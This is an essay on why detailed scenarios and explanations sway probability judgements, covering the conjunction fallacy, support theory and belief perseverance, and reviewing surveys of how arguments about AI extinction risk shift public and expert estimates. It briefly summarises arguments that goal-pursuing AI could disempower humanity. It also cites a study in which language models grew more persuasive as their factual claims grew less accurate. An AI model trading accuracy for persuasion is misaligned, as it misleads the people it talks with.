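When 24 students saw only one argument for each opinion, they rated an explanation almost as highly as a field study. Another 20 students compared eight kinds of support for the same opinion and rated the field study well above the explanations. These groups are small, and a student can call an argument strong without accepting its conclusion. Still, people usually read a catastrophe scenario or a safety case by itself, and the students had trouble telling an explanation from evidence when they saw only one argument.

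Brem and Rips think it is sometimes reasonable to rely on explanations. When nobody has any data, following an assumption to its conclusion can expose an inconsistency or suggest what to measure. They worry that people forget which parts of the argument they only assumed.

### Why a more detailed story can seem more likely

A scenario gives readers a sequence of events as well as reasons for them. Each added event lowers the probability of the whole sequence or leaves it unchanged, because two events can't both happen more often than one of them does. This is the *conjunction rule*, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them.

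In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates, published in 1983, was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

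Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay about the experiment, points out that for the same reason they couldn't have taken the shorter version to mean a suspension without an invasion. It is harder to rule out that the longer version reminded forecasters of a cause they would otherwise have missed. In that case 0.47% might be the better estimate, but the two averages still can't both be right.

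Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a cause tends to raise an estimate when the cause would explain the event, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't obvious. Forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall along with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. This effect was smaller than the one for Poland, perhaps because anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of a price rise.

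The fallacy also appears when people have money at stake. In another experiment, students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was identical to another except for an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, compared with 62% of those who only imagined playing.

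The wording of the question matters a great deal, though. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because everyone in it also belongs to the first. When the question was how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% made this mistake. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies. It is difficult to ask about frequencies when an event can happen only once, such as humanity losing control of AI.

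### A chain of five likely steps

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The steps don't have to be independent, because each 80% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones happened. A reader who judges the story by how plausible each step seems might give it about 80%, although its probability is about 33%. If each step has a 70% chance instead, the whole scenario has a 17% chance, so overestimating every step by ten percentage points nearly doubles the scenario's estimated probability. Long scenarios, such as the AI forecast *AI 2027*, have many more than five steps.

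The calculation gives the probability of this scenario, but the same ending might come about in other ways. If there is a 10% chance of another route whenever this one fails, the probability of the ending is 0.328 + 0.672 × 0.10, or about 39%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probability by scenarios leads people to overrate outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, relative to equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A reader could therefore overestimate the probability of one route to catastrophe and still underestimate the probability of catastrophe as a whole.

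### Describing the same event in more detail

*Support theory*, which Tversky proposed in 1994 with Derek Koehler, the author of the 1991 review of explanation experiments, concerns how the description of an event affects its judged probability. On this theory, people judge descriptions and not the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

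P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing specific ways A could happen, which is called *unpacking*, tends to increase s(A) by bringing more reasons to mind. Suppose a woman feels 2 units of support for the idea that a bridge will close this year and 8 for the idea that it will stay open. She gives closure a 20% chance. If the question mentions flooding, a ship collision, metal fatigue "or any other cause", her support for closure might rise to 3, which would raise her estimate to 3/11, or 27%. The theory also predicts that if she estimates each cause separately, her estimates will usually add up to at least 27%.

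The two descriptions of the bridge refer to the same event, so 20% and 27% can't both be right. But the higher figure may be the better one, for instance if she had forgotten about ships. The conjunction fallacy, by contrast, is always an error, because a specific route to an event can't be more probable than the event. It is a mistake to give AI catastrophe a 5% chance and one detailed route to it a 10% chance, whatever the facts about AI. But if someone raises their estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 8% after reading about that route, they may have remembered a real danger or may have been swayed by a good story.

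Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking can also lower an estimate when the listed examples are atypical, perhaps because people then think of weak reasons instead of the stronger ones they would have thought of themselves.

### Simple explanations

Detail can make a story convincing, but people also like simple explanations. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested this preference with questions about a sick alien that had two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both symptoms, or two other diseases had caused one each. When people weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the more satisfying explanation.

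In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how common each disease was. Even when the two diseases together were ten times as probable as the single one, over a third of students chose the single one. As a group, they seemed to start by treating the simple explanation as about four times as likely as the complex one (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6), then adjust for the frequencies roughly as they should. People could overcome this preference in a later experiment, when Lombrozo made it unmistakable that the complex explanation was more probable.

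Choosing an explanation can also change what people remember of the evidence. In Lombrozo's third experiment, participants saw 75 aliens' test results for each disease, without totals. They then explained a patient's symptoms and estimated how common each disease was. Choosing a simple but unlikely explanation led people to overestimate how common its cause was. This error would be hard to notice, because the explanation would look more plausible than it should to anyone who later checked it against their memory of the frequencies.

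In this research, an explanation is simple if it has few unexplained causes, so a long story can be simple. For example, a scenario in which everything follows from one AI system having the wrong goals has a single root cause, however many uncertain steps come after it.

People don't always prefer simpler explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, reports a strong preference for one cause over two when there were two independent effects to explain. The preference was modest in another causal arrangement and reversed in a third. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2018), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts. People might therefore find a detailed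 scenario with a single root cause more believable for both reasons.

### Explanations written by AI systems

Language models can easily produce long, detailed explanations, whether or not those explanations are right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Because the questions had known answers, this is evidence of overconfidence. People's estimates improved when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

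Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, studied almost 77,000 people who discussed political issues with AI models. Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Readers can often sensibly assume that a writer who gives many specific facts knows the subject, but that assumption was less reliable with these models. Participants rated how much they agreed with political positions, not how probable an event was.

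## When explaining a hypothesis should raise belief in it

A person can learn something by working out how an event could happen, even without being given new facts. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a cyberattack will black out most of her country within ten years. Her main reason for doubt is that she can't see how anyone would do it. She then thinks about how the electricity grid works and finds a method that would succeed. She no longer has that reason for doubt, so she should now think the attack is more likely.

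How much higher depends on how often she would find a workable method for an attack that never comes. Say she has a 90% chance of finding one if the attack is going to happen, and a 60% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, so her discovery is fairly weak evidence. The table keeps the 90% fixed and varies the 60%.

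| Chance of finding a method if no attack is coming | Estimate if she finds one | Estimate if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row she would find a method equally often either way, so finding one should not change her estimate. People who can think of a plausible story for almost anything are in this position, because their success reflects their imagination rather than any fact about the grid.

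Failing to find a method should lower her estimate, as the right-hand column shows. In the 60% row, she has a 63% chance of succeeding, which would raise her estimate to about 14%, and a 37% chance of failing, which would lower it to about 3%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is exactly 10%. She therefore can't expect the exercise to make her more confident on average. If she does expect that, she should already be more confident.

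So succeeding at an easy task can't justify a large change. Her estimate after succeeding can be no higher than her original estimate divided by the chance she gave herself of succeeding. Merely finding an explanation could justify the gap between 46% and 69% in Hirt and Markman's baseball experiment only if the fans had given themselves at least a one-in-three chance of failing to think of any way the Expos could win. People who knew a lot about baseball were almost certainly not that doubtful. But they might have found better reasons than they expected, and a comparison with a control group can't rule that out.

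### Groups that move in opposite directions

Experiments in which people explain opposite outcomes provide stronger evidence of error. The researcher decides at random who explains which outcome, so being asked to explain a Carter victory is no evidence about whether Carter will win. If only Carter's estimated chances had gone up, the students might all have learned that he was a strong candidate. But when groups move in opposite directions, as the readers of the two firefighter booklets did, they can't both be moving towards the truth.

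When explaining opposite outcomes moves people's forecasts apart, their average error can rise. Forecasters often measure error with the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a control group gives Carter a 50% chance of winning, students who explain a Carter victory give him 60%, and students who explain a Ford victory give him 40%. If Carter wins, the two explaining groups have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.26. If he loses, the errors swap and the average is the same. The control group's error is 0.25 whoever wins, so the explainers do worse on average.

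If two equally large groups move a distance d in opposite directions, their average squared error always rises by d², so small moves add little error. Moves of 10 percentage points add 0.01, while moves of 30 points add 0.09.

The groups often move by different amounts. In Hirt and Markman's version of the firefighter study, the groups shifted by +0.33 and −0.49, which is the same as both moving down by 0.08 and then each moving 0.41 in opposite directions. The shared movement could be learning, but the movement apart made their estimates worse on average than if everyone had stayed at the midpoint, whatever the true correlation is.

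This argument doesn't require a control group, because it depends only on the gap between the two groups. Experiments like Carroll's can therefore show that the assignment introduced error, even though they can't show which group's beliefs changed.

Anderson and colleagues add that the same student would presumably respond to different conditions as different students did. They infer that a student who came to believe in a positive relationship could have come to believe in a negative one "with equal ease". She can therefore ask herself what she would now think if she had received the other booklet.

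### Searching on one side only

A defender of the students could reply that each group remembered different true facts. People with different evidence can reasonably disagree, and nobody has to ignore a fact because a researcher's question brought it to mind.

Suppose a student knows three facts that favour Carter and three that favour Ford, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. She starts out giving Carter a 50% chance, then explains a Carter victory and remembers only the three facts on his side. Multiplying her even odds by 1.5 three times gives odds of 3.375 to 1, or a probability of 77%. A student with the same knowledge who explains a Ford victory ends up giving Carter 23%, even though both students' facts are true and their arithmetic is correct.

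Their mistake is to ignore how they found the facts. The student looked only for points in Carter's favour, and could have expected to find about three. Finding about that many tells her very little. If she had found ten, or none, she would have had a good reason to change her mind. She may also be counting the same facts twice, since she may already have taken them into account in her original 50%.

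Jurors who have heard only the prosecution face a similar problem. Everything the prosecutor said may be true, but a careful juror waits to hear the defence before deciding. The student has even less excuse for deciding early, because she can make the case for the other side herself.

People rarely know how many reasons to expect, so they can't make this correction precisely. The practical solution is to look for reasons on the other side too. Explaining a second plausible winner brought the baseball fans' estimates for the Expos back down, perhaps because their reasons for the Expos looked less impressive next to the reasons for another team.

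A better excuse is that some participants may not have known that the researchers chose the outcome at random. People usually ask for explanations of things that have happened or that seem likely to them. A student who assumed the experimenter had some reason for asking about Carter could sensibly have raised her estimate a little. This excuse doesn't apply to the debriefed firefighter students, because the researchers told them that they had been randomly assigned a relationship to explain.

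The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who becomes more confident by explaining something. An investigator who finds a broken fuel line in the wreckage of a plane has a good reason to explain how it could have caused the crash. She chose her hypothesis because of evidence, whereas the hypothesis that people explained in the experiments was picked at random. Similarly, the argument doesn't count against someone who looks for reasons on both sides and finds that one side has much better ones.

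### How much of a belief should survive

The same reasoning applies to belief perseverance. If the discredited cases made people think of real causes or sound evidence, as Anderson and colleagues allowed they might, those people should keep part of the new belief.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that risk-takers make better firefighters. She reads two cases that would multiply the odds by 4 if they were real. They also remind her of a genuine news report about a daring rescue, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. She believes the cases, so her odds are now 6 to 1, or 86%. When she learns that the researchers invented them, she should divide her odds by 4. That leaves 1.5 to 1, or 60%, because the news report is still evidence. If she stays at 86%, she is still counting the invented cases.

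Perseverance is therefore a mistake only if people keep more of the belief than their other evidence supports. Anderson and colleagues also point out that people are often right to be suspicious of a challenge to a theory that several sources support. A doctor shouldn't start doubting that smoking causes lung cancer because one of the many studies turns out to be fraudulent. The students in the firefighter study had far less support for what they had just come to believe.

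Even the student who stops at 60% may be too confident, because her search was one-sided. If she had read the other booklet, it might have reminded her of a reckless firefighter who died, and she would have ended up at 40%. She could have noticed this from the debriefing, which told her that other students had received the opposite evidence. But Anderson and colleagues assume that a debriefing doesn't usually lead people to explain the opposite result. They think people make that effort only when something striking or unexpected seems to need an explanation, and a result that nobody has observed doesn't seem to need one.

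### Beliefs whose reasons people have forgotten

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave a broader defence of keeping old beliefs in *Change in View* (1986). He argued against the *foundations theory*, which requires people to keep track of their original reasons for their beliefs and to abandon any belief they no longer have adequate reasons for. According to Feldman's (1989) review, Harman replied that people generally can't remember their reasons and shouldn't try to, because they would fill their minds with information they don't need. Most people can't say how they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it would be absurd to tell them to stop believing it.

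Harman preferred a *coherence theory*, on which people should give up a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good, not just because they have forgotten those reasons. Doyle (1992) reports in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that Harman took the perseverance experiments to show that people don't keep track of which beliefs justify which others, so they can't tell when new evidence undermines an old belief.

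This is a good defence of some everyday belief perseverance. Suppose a man reads in a newspaper that a chemical is dangerous, and a year later remembers the claim but not the article. If the newspaper then retracts the article, he may read the retraction without realising that his belief came from that article. On Harman's view, it isn't irrational for him to go on believing that the chemical is dangerous.

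Participants in the classic experiments can't easily use this defence, because they learned that the evidence was false soon after seeing it. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that a debriefing gives people the sort of positive reason for doubt that Harman's theory recognises. If so, perseverance after a debriefing is irrational even on Harman's theory, which is the most favourable to it.

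Godden's conclusion is most convincing for the false test scores. A woman who thinks she is good at recognising real suicide notes because she scored 24 out of 25 has no obvious reason to keep thinking so once she learns that the score was random. The firefighter students had more justification for keeping their belief, because the debriefing did not address their general reasons for it. Fully undermining their belief would have required them to realise that they could have explained the opposite relationship just as well. The fuller debriefing in the suicide-note experiments gave participants a similar reason to distrust their own thinking, which may be why it worked better.

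Other philosophical defenses of keeping old beliefs also depend on the original evidence having been sound. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz argues that someone whose evidence gets worse over time should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported, because dropping those beliefs would foreseeably make the person less accurate. That is plausible for someone who once had good evidence and lost it, but it doesn't justify keeping a belief based on invented evidence.

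Feldman thinks Harman goes too far, because people often acquire a new justification when they lose the old one. He couldn't remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. He thinks a belief that next Sunday will be sunny would be unjustified if he had no forecast to rely on and no such general grounds for trusting it. By this standard, a belief left over from an explanation task is usually hard to justify, because people get very little feedback on their theories of what makes a good firefighter, whereas they get plenty on the names of governors.

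There are also doubts about how much the limits of memory can prove. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, objects that a method of revising beliefs can be too hard for people without being irrational. He notes that it is easy to program a computer to record the reasons for its conclusions and delete any conclusion that loses its support. Doyle wrote such a program in 1979. Millgram adds that such a program could even accommodate Harman's principle by recording "nobody has challenged this" as a reason for a belief. That reason would lapse as soon as somebody challenged the belief. People can't record their reasons for everything they believe, but they can write them down for the few beliefs that matter most and check them when something turns out to be false.

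### Good explanations and likely ones

*Inference to the best explanation* is a respectable method in science. People who use it accept the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain what they have observed. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who investigated a deadly fever among women giving birth. Almost all the cases were in one of his hospital's two maternity wards. He ruled out causes that didn't differ between the wards, and inferred that medical students, who came to the worse-affected ward straight from autopsies, were infecting the women there. When he had the students disinfect their hands, the difference in cases between the wards disappeared.

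Semmelweis started with a known fact, the difference between the wards, and inferred a cause. People in a hypothetical explanation task explain an event that may never happen. Inference to the best explanation supports believing in a cause because the cause explains something that did happen, so it doesn't support believing that the hypothetical event will happen just because one can explain it.

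The firefighter students did reason like Semmelweis when they inferred a general theory from two cases. Lipton calls an explanation *self-evidencing* when what it explains is an essential part of the reason for believing it. For instance, astronomers infer that a star is moving away because this would explain why its light is shifted towards red. If the red shift turned out to be a fault in the telescope, they would lose that reason, however well the movement would have explained it. The same reasoning supports the view that the students should have believed their theory less after the debriefing.

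Semmelweis's method also suggests a test for the reasons people give in explanation tasks. A good answer to "why this ward and not the other?" has to mention something that differs between the wards. Similarly, a reason for expecting one outcome should favour it over the alternatives. A patient's loneliness could help explain either his suicide or his joining the Peace Corps, so it may favour neither.

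Lipton distinguishes the *likeliest* explanation, the one most probably true, from the *loveliest*, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely true but provides almost no understanding. Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that the features that make an explanation lovely, such as precision, simplicity and an account of the mechanism, also tend to count in a hypothesis's favour.

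Critics doubt that the guide is always reliable. *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?* argues that some of these virtues make a hypothesis more informative without making it more probable. Precision is an example, since "the attack will come in March" is more informative than "the attack will come this year" but can't be more likely. According to *Inference to the Best Explanation 2nd edition*, a review of Lipton's later book on the subject, Lipton accepts that probability theory gives the right answer when it conflicts with loveliness. Loveliness can still suggest which hypotheses to take seriously.

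Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015), in *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people can distinguish how well a hypothesis explains something from how probable it is. In one experiment, 671 students each read a short problem, such as one in which somebody drew a ball from one of two urns. Urn A contained 67% white balls and Urn B only white balls. Suppose there was a 25% chance that the person chose Urn B, and the ball was white. Urn B would explain a white ball better than Urn A, but the chance that the ball came from Urn B is still only 33%. The students' ratings of how well a hypothesis explained the draw depended on how strongly the hypothesis and the draw were statistically related, not on how probable the hypothesis had been beforehand. They could therefore recognise a good explanation without treating it as the most probable one.

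People did much worse with general claims about cause and effect. In the other experiment, 237 people read about invented studies, such as one in which 48% of heavy coffee drinkers and 13% of other people had high blood pressure. In other versions, the percentages were much closer, such as 25% and 22%. People rated how well each hypothesis explained the results, how strong the evidence was, and whether the hypothesis was plausible and causal. For believable hypotheses, the size of the difference between the groups barely affected the average rating, which was 5.08 out of 7 when the difference was large and 5.03 when it was small. Writing "causes" instead of "is associated with" raised the average from 4.74 to 5.32.

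## Studies of people before and after they hear arguments about AI risk

Several researchers have asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is, shown them an argument or a news story about it, and then asked again. These studies give a rough idea of how much such material changes people's stated estimates, but they are much less informative about why.

### Ten arguments and one about music

The most direct test on the general public is an informal survey by AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results of four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to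 5, and estimated the chance again.

Ten of the arguments were genuine, and most were only a few sentences long. One argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. On this argument, the systems will be competent enough to achieve them, so AI will control the future in ways that are bad for people. Another is that AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them.

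The eleventh argument was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. The genuine arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 percentage points. Since the average estimate was about 24% (the median was 11%), that increase multiplies the odds by only about 1.07. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because if people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as the observed 100 people to 75 would occur about 7% of the time.

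The control argument did surprisingly well. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two genuine arguments, and third from the top on how compelling people found it. AI Impacts calls this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. But with about 45 people per argument, the ranking is quite noisy. The post also doesn't give the average change for the control, so readers can't subtract it from the 1.3 points to see what the genuine arguments added.

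The argument from expert opinion did worst. As one reader of the post pointed out, it used 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. More than half of the participants probably started above that figure, so the experts' view gave them a reason to lower their estimates. The argument also doesn't explain how a catastrophe would happen, but its poor result may not be evidence that people need an explanation before they change their minds.

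### Answer formats and counterarguments

People answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice. Those with buttons gave lower estimates from the start, possibly because two of the buttons, "less than 1%" and "1–5%", made low answers seem more acceptable.

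The format in which people give their estimates can affect them far more than any argument. In the research announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. Readers noticed the difference, and an employee of the institute replied that its size had surprised the researchers too. Someone whose answer depends that much on the format may not have a definite probability in mind, in which case a change of one or two percentage points means very little.

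AI Impacts at first listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 gave the same answer. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall.

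This comparison is between different polls, not randomly assigned groups, so other differences could have contributed. The result resembles the laboratory finding that explaining a second outcome undoes the effect of explaining the first, but here the estimates fell below where people had started. A reminder that things could turn out differently would not obviously lower them that far. The written counterarguments probably gave people objections they hadn't thought of, or led them to think that AI Impacts itself considered the arguments weak. One reader proposed adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether estimates would go back up.

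### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey from a public event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. For instance, Kestin suggested that language models might understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

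In surveys before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The researchers could match the two surveys for 89 of about 180 attendees.

About 61% of people chose the same range before and after. Using the middle of each range, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was.

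Chance is a poor explanation for the rise, because 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that a person who changes their answer has a 29-in-35 chance of moving up, compared with the hypothesis that up and down are equally likely. The ratio is strong evidence that answers tended to move up, but it does not show whether the audience had good reasons to move or how dangerous AI is.

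People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before. The "expert" row covers ten self-described experts, only two of whom changed their answers, so it doesn't show that experts react differently. People also answered the familiarity question only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might have concluded that they had known less than they thought, which would exaggerate the pattern.

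Confidence rose too, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. People whose estimates went up also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but it doesn't show that they learned anything. Hirt and Markman's baseball fans became more confident about the Expos after explaining how the team could win, even though nobody had given them any new information.

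The audience was very unusual. Its median estimate before the event was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%, though their question didn't assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. People who attend a talk with this title are presumably interested in the argument, and many may already have been sympathetic to it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found Soares unconvincing, the results from people who answered both surveys would overstate his effect.

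The survey also had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture. Anonymity reduced the social pressure to agree with the speaker but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, couldn't remove it. The speaker helped write both the book and the paper, so he had an obvious interest in the event being persuasive. This is no reason to doubt the figures, but it would be worth running a similar survey at an event organized by somebody else.

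### News stories about extinction

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, ran an earlier study with a similar design and a less committed audience. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online for ten surveys of 50 people each. In each survey, everyone read the same article or watched the same video about AI and extinction. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

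This multiplies the odds by about 1.6, much more than in the AI Impacts survey. News reports and videos are longer than a summary of an argument, and they come from outlets that people may trust. The two studies also asked different people different questions, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

Georgiadis reports much of her data as gains in "awareness". A participant counted as more aware if they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction than before, or mentioned it for the first time. By this measure, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware, depending on the item. Anyone who ranked AI lower counted as showing no effect, so random changes in people's answers would produce apparent gains. The average estimates don't have this problem, because decreases offset increases. The word "awareness" also implies that the higher estimate is better informed,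 which a before-and-after survey can't show.

A CNN video featuring Stephen Hawking seemed especially effective. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of the study credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another thought reputation couldn't be the explanation, and credited how well James Barrat, another speaker in the video, presented his case. The study can't separate these effects, because everyone who watched the video saw both men and heard the same facts.

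*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest and best controlled experiments on this subject. Its three preregistered studies randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to groups. Three groups read five headlines, with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

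In the first study, reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third study, the increase was 0.25 points on the same scale and 0.31 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The 0.31-point increase was about 3% of the scale's length, compared with about 6% for the 0.25-point increase, and was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

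The control group rules out the possibility that people give higher answers simply because they are asked a question twice. But the question about capability asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" an outcome. A person can become more convinced that AI could wipe out humanity without becoming more convinced that it will. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that their original measure mixed different things, and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later studies. The consistent effect they report is on capability. This would be expected if the headlines mainly made a disaster easier to imagine, although people may also have taken the headlines as evidence of what AI can do.

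In a survey experiment described by UC Merced, researchers told people that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. People who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was distant. The experiment was about jobs, not catastrophe, and all three messages made the same claim about what AI would do, so it mainly shows that a date by itself may not worry people much.

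Few experiments seem to have tested the opposite message, that AI is safe or under control. The closest test is probably in Hoes and Gilardi's studies, where one group read about AI's benefits. But describing AI's benefits isn't the same as arguing that it is safe. Someone who reads that AI will help to cure cancer may conclude that it is more powerful than they had realised, and worry more. As a result, there is no figure for arguments that AI is safe comparable to the 1.3 or 6.8 points by which arguments and news stories about catastrophe raised people's estimates.

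### Experts who read a warning

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, most of them academics. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, didn't mention extinction and was the baseline.

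Before and after the reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's text is the most like an AI catastrophe scenario, since Field chose it as a vivid and emotional account of the near future. Participants responded to it much as they did to the magazine article.

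The study is too small for that to be important evidence against the power of detailed scenarios. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, so the study would almost certainly have missed effects like those in the headline experiments. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those with strong views in either direction may have been keener to reply.

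Field suggests that experts resist changing their minds because they have settled views of AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. He also found that those who knew less about AI safety were less worried, and suggests that some of their scepticism comes from not knowing the research. For example, those familiar with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

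But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same correlation. Field's experiment is some evidence against his suggestion, because giving experts something to read made little difference, although reading one text for a few minutes is much less than knowing a subject well. The results from the Harvard audience don't support it either. Before the event, attendees who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who didn't, though everyone there had chosen to come.

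When Brem and Rips's students saw an explanation alone, they often rated it almost as highly as a field study. At least some experts evidently notice the difference between explanation and evidence. One of Field's participants complained that the reading contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

### Months of argument

A short text might have little effect on experts because they have no chance to ask questions or think it over. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more time in a 2022 tournament for specialists in threats to humanity and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part over four months. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

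The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The institute wrote in its announcement that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. They add that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years, when events could soon have proved them wrong.

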